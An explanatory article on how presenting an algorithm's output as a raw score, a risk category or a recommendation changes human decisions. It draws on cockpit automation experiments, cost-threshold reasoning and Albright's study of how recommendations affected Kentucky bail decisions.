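# Scores, risk categories and recommendations: how the form of an algorithm's output changes human decisions

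## What separates a score, a risk category and a recommendation?

A risk assessment algorithm uses facts about a person, such as age, past convictions, blood results or missed payments, to estimate how likely an event is, such as a missed court date, a malignant tumour or a loan default. In most of the courts, hospitals and banks that use these tools, a human still makes the final decision, so the tool's designers have to choose what to show the decision-maker. They can show a raw score, which is either a number of points on a scale or an estimated probability. They can show a risk category, which is a range of scores that share a name, grade or colour, such as "high risk" or a red flag. Or they can show a recommendation to take a specific action, such as releasing a defendant, treating a patient or refusing a loan.

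A score, a risk category and a recommendation can all come from the same calculation. A doctor's screen can show a patient's 30% chance of cancer as "30%", "high risk" or "refer for surgery". Whether the doctor then decides differently is an empirical question. It has some practical importance because people who sell or adopt these tools often say that the tool only informs a decision that somebody else makes. That defence assumes a clear line between informing and deciding, so it helps to know where that line is.

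### Four stages of a decision

Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms made this distinction well before it mattered to courts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages, modelled on how people process information: information acquisition (gathering facts), information analysis (working out what the facts imply about the present or the future), decision selection (choosing among possible actions) and action implementation (carrying out the choice). A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. Sebok and Wickens (2017) point out in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* that, at the decision stage, one system may suggest an action and wait, while another acts unless the operator vetoes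 it in time.

In a laboratory task from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and dealt with faults such as a leaking valve. One aid only named the fault. Another also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student had confirmed them. The analysis–decision boundary separates the first aid from the second. It is the line between estimating what is or will be the case and choosing what to do about it. A raw score falls on the analysis side and a recommendation on the decision side.

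At least one regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), classifies products this way. Its March 2024 guidance puts systems that organise information or make predictions from it in Level 1A, and systems that help the user choose among courses of action in Level 1B. A system that suggests a single radio frequency, which the user may accept or amend, is in Level 1B. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level if they are in doubt. More recently it has listed a Level 0, for analysis that has no link to decision-making and does not interact directly with the end user. A score given to a judge would presumably not qualify for Level 0. The scheme is still being revised, and EASA (2026) took comments until August 12 on a draft that extends the guidance to more autonomous systems.

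### What a recommendation adds to a probability

To get from a probability to an action, somebody has to say how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability of the bad event, and suppose the choice is between acting (operating, detaining, refusing the loan) and holding back. Acting when the event was never going to happen is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Holding back when the event does happen is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

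(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The same score, p = 0.30, can lead to opposite recommendations depending on how bad each mistake is. If a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 4, the threshold for acting is 1/5, or 0.20. The recommendation is then to act, because the expected loss is 0.70 for acting and 1.20 for holding back. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50 and the recommendation is to hold back.

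Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for the general case, in which correct decisions may also have costs, and showed that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility, such as by refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's illustration, a bank loses the full sum if it approves a fraudulent payment and gains 2% of the sum if it approves an honest one. Refusing a bad payment is worth $20 to the bank, while refusing an honest one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only above 23%. A fraud score of 10% supports refusing the larger payment and approving the smaller one. Elkan notes that standard classification software, which leaves costs out, aims for the fewest errors and so implicitly uses a threshold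 of 0.5, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

A recommendation therefore contains a value judgment that a probability does not, about how bad each kind of error is. Choosing what to predict, such as rearrest rather than conviction, also involves a value judgment. Once that choice is made, outcomes can show whether the probabilities were accurate, but not whether a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. In Sebok and Wickens's example, a doctor and an automated adviser who disagree about surgery may agree entirely about the diagnosis and differ only over how bad an unnecessary operation would be.

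### Why the risk band is the hard case

For every risk category, someone has to choose a cutoff, the score at which the label changes. The category still looks like analysis because a label such as "high risk" describes the patient and doesn't name an action.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, compared risk thresholds for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They weighted each outcome by the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors catch, 5 for surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Catching a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. They compared this threshold with two cutoffs that analysts commonly take straight from the data.

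| Cutoff | Reason for choosing it | Cancers above the cutoff | Benign tumours below it | Label for a patient at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Costs of each outcome | 98% | 61% | High risk |
| 31% | Fewest misclassified patients | 88% | 85% | Low risk |
| 41% | Share of patients in the data with cancer | 83% | 88% | Low risk |

The model is the same in every row. Choosing 31% because it minimises errors involves a value judgement. As Wynants and colleagues explain, it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. (Weighting the two errors equally implies a cutoff of 50% if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 30% of the patients it puts at 30% turn out to have cancer. The data presumably gave 31% because of imperfect calibration and chance variation in the sample.) The harm from each error also varies from place to place. Where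 specialists have long waiting lists, a false positive delays somebody else's treatment, so the cutoff should be higher.

Bands also involve coarsening, which means replacing a fine-grained score with fewer, broader values. With a cutoff of 6%, patients with risks of 7% and 90% are both labelled "high risk", while a patient at 5% is not, even though her risk is close to that of the patient at 7%. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer to show the number, especially when patients want to weigh the options themselves. They make an exception for emergencies, where staff have no time to deliberate and risk groups tied to actions are useful.

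Whether a risk category is analysis or a recommendation seems to depend on how someone set the cutoff and what happens to the people above it. If an analyst sorts patients into fifths by score and attaches no action to the labels, the categories are still analysis, though less precise than the scores. But national cancer referral guidelines, for example, tell doctors to refer patients above a 3% threshold, so a label meaning "above 3%" is in effect a recommendation to refer, even if it isn't worded as one. Under the simple rule above, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, whatever the type of cancer. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* argues against using the same threshold for every cancer, because the harms of investigation and the benefits of early treatment differ from one cancer to another.

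### From no algorithm to an automatic rule

A band can even cross the boundary without any change in its wording, as when a policy of 2011 in Kentucky attached bail advice to risk levels that judges could already see. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, who studied that change, calls a recommendation the product of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and arranges decision systems on a spectrum with four settings:

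1. The decision-maker gets nothing from an algorithm.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction only.
3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Much of the research on algorithms compares people deciding alone with algorithms deciding alone, to see which does better. Other studies compare people deciding alone with people who are given a prediction, with or without a recommendation, and may ignore it. A study that introduces a prediction and a recommendation together cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires comparing decisions made with a prediction alone to decisions made with the same prediction and a recommendation. The spectrum has no separate place for risk categories, and Albright counts Kentucky's low, moderate and high levels as predictions. That is reasonable for her purpose, but it means the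 comparison does not show how the labels themselves affect decisions.

### Agreement is not deference

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people and a judge releases 88 of them. Agreement, meaning how often the human decision matches the algorithm's output for whatever reason, is 88%. The other 12 decisions are overrides. Deference is the change in a decision caused by seeing the output. If the judge would have released 85 of the 100 anyway, the tool changed the result for only three people, so her deference is 3 percentage points even though she usually agrees with it. A second judge, who would have released 40 people unaided and releases 70 with the tool, has lower agreement, at 70%, but his deference is 30 percentage points, ten times hers.

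In their review of the experimental literature, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same complaint that studies measuring only how closely people align with an AI do not show how the advice influenced them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the choice the person would have made alone. Reliance is undefined when the two match. If the tool never moved either judge away from a choice that already matched its recommendation, the first judge followed it in 3 of the 15 cases where she would have disagreed, or 20%, and the second in 30 of 60, or half.

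This measure requires each person's unaided choice in each case. In a laboratory, researchers can get it by asking participants to choose before and after seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and 20 used novices. Nobody asks a working judge to rule twice on the same defendant, so studies of real decisions have to compare groups of cases.

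Deferring to advice may also be sensible, even when the advice turns out to be incorrect. If failing to act when action is needed is four times as bad as acting unnecessarily, then advice to act at a probability of 0.30 is right, although the action will prove unnecessary seven times in ten. Hindsight is therefore a poor test of advice under uncertainty, yet many researchers count following such advice as over-reliance whenever it proves incorrect. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by judging people against a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

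### Three ways to measure deference

A randomised trial assigns the algorithm's output to some cases by chance. The cases with and without it are then alike on average, so a difference in the decisions is the effect of the output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 75.5% when the judge could. Only the increase of about 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) reflects deference to the tool, since the judge would have reached the rest of the agreement without it. A trial of this kind measures the combined effect of the prediction and the form in which it is presented. Researchers would have to randomise the form and give both groups the same prediction to isolate the effect of the form.

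A difference-in-differences comparison uses a change that affected some cases and not others. Suppose a court's risk tool starts to recommend release for low-risk defendants only. Their release rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the rate for high-risk defendants, who get no new recommendation, rises from 20% to 25%. The 5-point rise in the second group is used to estimate how much the low-risk rate would have risen anyway, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 20 − 5 = 15 points. This estimate is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. If the police had also stopped arresting people for minor offences that month, the low-risk group might have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool.

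A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. People at 29% and 31% carry almost the same risk, so if the detention rate jumps at 30%, where "moderate" turns into "high", the label or the advice attached to it is the likely cause. The method therefore suits questions about the form of an output, but it provides no evidence about people far from the cutoff. It can also mislead if something else changes at the same score. In Kentucky, other relevant factors also shifted at the line between moderate and high risk, so Albright compared the jump after the recommendations were introduced with the jump that existed before.

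## What did cockpit and air-defence experiments find about status and command displays?

The first experiments to compare information with advice came from air defence and aviation. Researchers there distinguished status displays, which show the situation, from command displays, which show the operator what to do. The analysis–decision boundary lies between the two.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had 32 people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group had no aid, and the other three saw status information about each aircraft, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was right, the three aided groups did better than the unaided one, and no type of aid had a clear advantage. A wrong recommendation hurt performance more than wrong status information did. With about eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences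 between the aids.

### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

The best-known experiment of this kind concerned ice on aircraft. Ice on either the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the remedies conflict. For a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while for a tail stall the pilot raises the nose and retracts the flaps. Pilots also have trouble telling the two apart, because they usually can't see the tail. In the research team's survey, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they mainly detected ice by looking for it.

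Sarter and Schroeder (2001) randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to fly with no aid (the baseline group), with a status display that showed where ice had formed on the aircraft, or with a command display that showed how to respond to it. Both displays were right 70% of the time. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tail and four had no ice.

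Pilots handled the ice better with either display when it was correct, but worse than the baseline when it was wrong. Performance fell most with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues, who review the experiment, attribute the harm mainly to pilots following the aid even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it.

The harm was large. In figures that do not separate the two displays, pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the average stall rate with an aid is 0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89%, or about 39%, which is worse than having no aid at all. For the aid to break even, its reliability r would have to satisfy

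18r + 89(1 − r) = 30,

which gives r ≈ 0.83. This is a rough calculation that counts only stalls. Still, an aid that is right more often than not can do net harm if people follow it when it's wrong.

The location of the ice determined the right response, so a pilot who knew that the ice was on the tail, and remembered the training, already had all the information that the command display could offer. Extra information therefore can't explain why the command display did more harm than the status display. Presumably it did more harm because pilots no longer had to work out a response themselves, and while doing so they might have noticed that something was wrong.

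Manzey and colleagues describe the command display as showing the icing condition along with the advice, but the research team described it as showing only the response. If the team's version is right, the experiment replaced a diagnosis with a recommendation. Most courts and hospitals that adopt recommendations add them to a score or category still on the screen, which may do less harm than replacing it.

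Sarter and Schroeder tested only pilots, but they concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work such as medicine, space flight and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They also saw a case for command displays when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, and some wrong actions are acceptable. They favoured status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

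### Later tests in the laboratory

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, asked people to pair targets with military units. One aid organised the relevant information. Three others went further towards making the decision, and the most directive named the single best pairing. Manzey and colleagues report that every aid helped when it was accurate, and that inaccurate advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a specific best choice. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time, and wrong advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did at the 80% level. A better model may therefore not solve the problem, because people may stop checking advice that is usually right.

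Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their own experiment with a simulated space capsule. They expected the more automated aids to produce more commission errors, in which a person follows an aid that is wrong. But participants' tendency to rely on the aid without proper checking was about the same for all three aids, including the one that only named the fault.

The task may explain this. Once students accepted a diagnosis, they mostly just had to pick the matching repair from a menu and keep the system stable in the meantime, so a wrong diagnosis led to a wrong repair with or without advice. They could have caught the mistake, since most diagnoses could be checked with two to four readings, each opened with a mouse click. In earlier experiments with nearly the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it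 fully. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some people followed the aid even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Some of them discounted the readings, and others seem to have looked at them without taking them in.

This is a problem for the idea that analysis is safe because a human still chooses the action. If a diagnosis leaves only one sensible action, a person who accepts the diagnosis has more or less accepted the action too.

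### What the 18-experiment review can support

In 2014, Manzey's group and Wickens, who had helped devise the four-stage model, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or reached a later stage, so a recommendation ranked above a diagnosis. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the reviewers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

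The review found that more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (tau of 0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. People also tended to lose track of the situation as automation increased, though this relationship was weaker (−0.29, from 11 experiments).

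The most relevant result for scores and recommendations comes from six experiments in which the aids moved from analysis to choosing an action. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The reviewers concluded that the drawbacks of automation are most likely at this transition.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. In one, the space-capsule experiment, performance dropped only among students whose aid had carried out the repair itself. Students who had received recommendations did not do measurably worse by hand than those who had received only a diagnosis. That experiment therefore suggests that the drop occurs one stage later, when the aid goes from recommending a repair to carrying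 it out.

A breakdown also differs from a mistake, because the operator knows the aid has stopped working and has to manage without it. A judge or doctor is more likely to face an aid that still works but gives a misleading answer. The icing and targeting experiments are closer to that situation, so they give more reason to worry about recommendations than the pooled figure does.

### Recent cockpit displays

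A helicopter experiment came close to changing only the form of an output, not the calculation behind it. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) had eight pilots fly a simulated course around areas of bad weather. Their software tested about 20,000 possible turning points between the helicopter and its next target, and worked out which ones gave a safe route and how long each route was. An advisory display used the results to suggest one route. A constraint display used the same results to show the range of routes that would work, and left the choice to the pilot. A baseline display showed only the map, the weather and the targets, with distances that ignored the weather.

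The researchers limited the software to routes with a single turn so that pilots could learn its limits quickly. They then included situations it was not built to handle. Pilots found the best solution in 14 of 16 such cases with the baseline display, which was a plain map, and in 14 of 16 with the constraint display, but in only 6 of 16 with the advisory display, which suggested a route. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because only eight pilots took part.

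The pilots still preferred the advisory display, most strongly in the situations where it misled them. A hospital or court that chooses a format by asking staff which they prefer could easily pick the worse one.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport because of a technical fault, a sick passenger or bad weather. Good pilots prepare for this before anything goes wrong, so the researchers built a system that provides what they call continuous support. It monitors nearby airports throughout a normal flight and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. Another version appeared only in an emergency, when it ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. The study had 32 professional pilots work through realistic scenarios with continuous support, recommendations, both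 or neither.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters outside the system's limits, and they accepted this support more readily than recommendations. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. Combining the two may therefore keep some of the speed of advice without losing the pilot's own reasoning, provided that the reasoning starts first. However, the researchers also found that continuous support can be disrupted.

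The study doesn't isolate the effect of the output's form, because continuous support differed from recommendations in timing as well as content. Continuous support also involved judgment. A yellow highlight marks an airport that only just meets some criterion, so the highlight depends on a chosen cutoff, as a risk band does.

### From the cockpit to the courtroom

In the icing experiment, the researchers knew whether ice was on the wings, on the tail or nowhere, so they could count how often pilots followed bad advice. Researchers can't use outcomes in the same way to determine whether advice to detain a defendant was bad, because that advice rests partly on a value judgment about the two kinds of error. Pilots and display designers have little reason to disagree about such a judgment, because they all want to avoid a stall. The cockpit experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether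 a judge who sees a recommendation adopts the value judgment it rests on.

These experiments are more useful on the narrower question of whether advice discourages people from looking at other evidence. A pilot in a stall has only seconds to check the aid, whereas a loan officer can often spend an hour on a file. This suggests that advice should have a weaker effect in a bank than in a cockpit. Emergency departments are closer to the cockpit, and so are some bail hearings, which can be over in a few minutes. But people don't always use the time they have. Many of the students with the space capsule didn't check a diagnosis, even though they could have done so in a few clicks.

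Feedback probably has the opposite effect. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than its successes did, so a visible mistake can correct excessive trust. A pilot who follows bad advice into a stall learns about it at once, but a judge who detains someone on a tool's advice never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, and a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a tool is too cautious, its users never see most of its mistakes, and they may have little reason to trust it less.

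## Does a recommendation change detention decisions when the risk information stays the same?

Judges and lenders see the harm when they are too lenient, but rarely when they are too strict. McKay (2025) suggests in *Who decides?* that this may push them to be harsher than they should be. A recommendation could weaken or strengthen that pressure without telling them anything new about the case.

### Information or cover

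One theory is that a recommendation only conveys information. A judge who hears "release" infers that the defendant's risk is low and decides accordingly. If she already knows the risk, the recommendation should make no difference.

The other theory is that a recommendation lets a judge share some of the blame with whoever wrote it. If she follows an official recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation. She may therefore release more people even though her view of their risk hasn't changed.

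Albright built a model in which the two theories make different predictions. The judge chooses between money bail, which the defendant has to pay to leave jail, and lenient bail, which lets the defendant leave without paying. With lenient bail, the judge risks blame for misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses court or the police arrest him again. With money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail, which also has some cost for the judge. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge for misconduct by a defendant who paid money bail, because the judge had at least been strict. The judge therefore sets money bail when

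Pr(detention) × C_detention < Pr(misconduct) × C_blame.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay it, and that the judge counts each detention as a loss of 2. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and the judge counts the blame for it as a loss of 10, lenient bail has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose a recommendation of lenient bail cuts the loss from blame to 6, while the chance of misconduct stays at 15%. The expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, which is less than 1.0, so the judge releases the defendant without payment.

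The recommendation cuts the blame from 10 to 6, which raises the judge's threshold for setting money bail from a 10% chance of misconduct (1.0/10) to about 17% (1.0/6). Only defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 10% and 17% get a different decision, so even a large cut in blame will change few decisions if few defendants are in that range.

Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist said it would be hard to let someone go after a tool had rated that person high risk. This concerned a risk label rather than a recommendation, so a label may be enough to shift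 blame. The Milwaukee case also seems to conflict with the assumption that money bail protects officials from blame, because the man did have to post bail, even though the amount was low.

### When departing from advice has a price

In Albright's model, the penalty for a mistake is smaller when the decision-maker followed the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead assume that going against advice increases the penalty for a mistake.

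They give an institutional reason and a psychological one. A doctor whose patient is harmed by an unusual procedure has to show that it did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager who hires a bad employee has more to justify if an algorithm advised against the hire. The psychological reason comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If the recommended action is the reference point, a mistake that the advice would have prevented feels worse than the same mistake made by following the advice.

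These penalties change the level of risk at which a judge detains a defendant. Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to a needless detention and 4 to a wrongful release, so she detains when the risk is above 20%. Suppose also that mistakes made against advice feel twice as bad to her.

| Advice | Loss from needless detention | Loss from wrongful release | Judge detains above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
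| Detain | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Release | 2 | 4 | 33% |

Without the tool's advice, the judge would release a defendant if she believed his risk was 15% and detain him if she believed it was 30%. She would reverse either decision if the tool advised the opposite.

In practice, judges probably face larger penalties for mistaken releases than for needless detentions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a judge may face no scrutiny for a needless detention. If judges followed advice only because they feared scrutiny for defying it, advice to detain would have a strong effect and advice to release a weak one. In Albright's model, advice to release can also have a strong effect, because advice protects judges from blame for mistakes that people notice.

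McLaughlin and Spiess prove that these penalties make people follow advice more often and decide worse on average. The judge gives too little weight to things that she knows and the algorithm doesn't, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. A recommendation can even be worse than none if the penalty is so large that she departs from advice only when she is certain. Her decisions are then close to the algorithm's own, which is worse if she would have done better alone. The distortion tends to be greater in hard cases, where a mistake is likely whatever she does.

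They also find that the best recommendation can differ from the action the algorithm would take if it decided alone. In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm have separate and equally useful evidence. If the judge feels no extra penalty for releasing people against advice, the tool helps her most by recommending detention for the riskier half of cases. This holds however bad each kind of mistake is, because she takes that into account herself. If she is afraid to release people against advice, the tool should recommend detention for fewer than half. Answering "don't know" when the tool is unsure can also help.

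McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that a designer should not add a recommendation for a judge who already has the score, because it would convey no new information and could only distort her decision. However, they also consider scores that work as implicit recommendations, as when a doctor reads a high risk as advice to order a test. They show that withholding scores close to the threshold can improve decisions in such cases. Those scores are of little help in choosing between the two actions, and without them the judge goes back to relying on her own information.

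These results come from a model in which the judge and the designer agree, before any advice, on how bad each mistake is. Albright points out that a recommendation may be useful when they disagree. If judges set money bail too often because the public sees their mistakes only when they are lenient, advice to be lenient moves them closer to what the designer wants, which is an improvement only if the designer is right about how bad each mistake is.

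### Kentucky's bail calls

Albright tested the theories in Kentucky, where judges had information about risk before they had recommendations. After an arrest, a pretrial officer who worked for the courts interviewed the defendant and filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points, a failure to appear in court usually added 2, and a prior felony conviction added 1. The total could range from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high.

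Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who couldn't pay bail couldn't use a bond company. In a later Kentucky case that McKay describes, a judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

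On June 8, 2011, a new law took effect that recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and it did not change the points or levels. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature was responding to a rapid rise in the number of people incarcerated, and it chose a lenient cutoff. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. The law recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, though a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

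Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011, to June 30, 2013, when the checklist didn't change. She reconstructed each defendant's points from court records, so she could compare people whom the judges couldn't tell apart by score. The law also made other changes. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so she excluded those offences.

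### How much more often judges granted lenient bail

Albright first used a difference-in-differences comparison, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group because their recommendation didn't change. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail. Relative to the high-risk group, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half. Her table shows 16 percentage points and 142,466 observations, so the text and the table may use slightly different samples. Adding detailed controls for the charge, judge, county and defendant made little difference to the estimate.

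The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13. It increased by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% for defendants who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18% for those who scored 13. The blame theory predicts an increase at all these scores, because judges had the same legal protection from blame at every score below 14.

These figures imply that judges still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Agreement with the recommendation was therefore fairly low, but judges still deferred to it substantially. In later years, they moved back towards their earlier practice.

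This comparison has less than three months of data from before the law, which is a short time in which to check that the two groups had been moving in parallel. It would also exaggerate the difference between the groups if judges took the law's silence on high-risk defendants as a hint to be stricter with them. This probably didn't happen, because the rate of lenient bail for those defendants hardly changed.

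Albright's other comparison focuses on defendants close to the cutoff. After the law, those just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. But the judge also heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the upper one, and about 40% of the moderate group had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60% of the high group. These differences also existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap puts the recommendation's estimated effect at 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

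### Judges who had not been using the risk levels

Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level on the call, but afterwards they had to. Some judges may therefore have started to hear the risk level and the recommendation at the same time. If so, part of the 6.2 percentage points is the effect of new information about risk, which Albright was trying to exclude.

The court records don't show what officers and judges discussed. Albright estimated how often judges had been using the levels by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The law made the same recommendation, lenient bail, on both sides of that cutoff.

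| Cutoff | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Did the advice differ across the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points | No |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 percentage points | 12.7 percentage points | Only after the law |

At the lower cutoff, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it (7.9/9.9). It would have been 100% if judges had always used the levels before the law and zero if they had never used them, which suggests that they had been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

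In the other 20% of cases, the risk level was new to the judge. Let L be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation alone is then

6.2 − 0.20 × L.

Albright assumes that a "high" label and a felony record cannot make judges more lenient, so L is at least 0. L is at most about 8.1 (6.5/0.80), because 80% of L cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation therefore increased lenient bail for defendants near the cutoff by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, a relative increase of 30–40%. The November 2024 version of the paper reported 40%, and the April 2025 version gives the range.

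The true effect could well be outside this range, which reflects only uncertainty about L and is not a margin of error. The calculation treats the other estimates as exact, although the data from before the law are thin and the 2-point change at the lower cutoff could easily be chance. It also assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both cutoffs, and that judges who were new to the levels responded to them as the others did.

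Lenient bail fell by 9.9 percentage points at the lower cutoff, where the risk level changed from "low" to "moderate" but the advice stayed the same. That is more than the estimated effect of the recommendation at the upper cutoff, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because lenient bail was more common among defendants with lower scores. Judges also didn't know the points, so the level gave them real information about risk. Still, a risk category seems able to affect decisions at least as much as a recommendation.

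Albright also looked at defendants whose low risk was obvious without any tool. This group, 7% of cases, faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, meaning no convictions, no pending cases and no missed court dates. A judge who heard those facts would learn almost nothing more from the words "low risk". Yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that recommendations only convey information about risk, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many judges had been using the risk levels.

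### What else could explain the rise

Albright's results show that something other than risk information changed judges' decisions, but they don't show that blame was the reason. She told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her wording seems to have become more cautious. In the November 2024 abstract she says recommendations give judges "reputational cover", while in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website she says only that they change "the cost of certain decisions".

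An alternative explanation is that judges had to give a reason for an override. Saying "flight risk" takes a second, but the judge has to think of it first and may notice that it isn't true of the defendant. If this requirement caused the effect, a tool that gave the same advice but let people ignore it without giving a reason would have a smaller effect.

The advice also came from a legislature, and judges are used to taking direction from statutes. Some may have concluded that the state regarded jail as more harmful than they had thought. In the numerical example above, if the judge's estimate of the harm from money bail rose from 1.0 to 1.6, the judge would choose lenient bail at 1.5, even with the blame still at 10. Both explanations predict more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest, so Albright's data can't distinguish them. The difference matters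 for other tools, because a recommendation from a software company has much less authority than a statute and may protect judges less from blame.

Older research on sentencing guidelines suggests that advice can affect sentences without a new law. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright discusses, studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The errors changed the recommendation but not the crime or the offender, and judges' sentences shifted in the same direction. Guidelines have official backing, though, so this too is evidence about advice from an authority.

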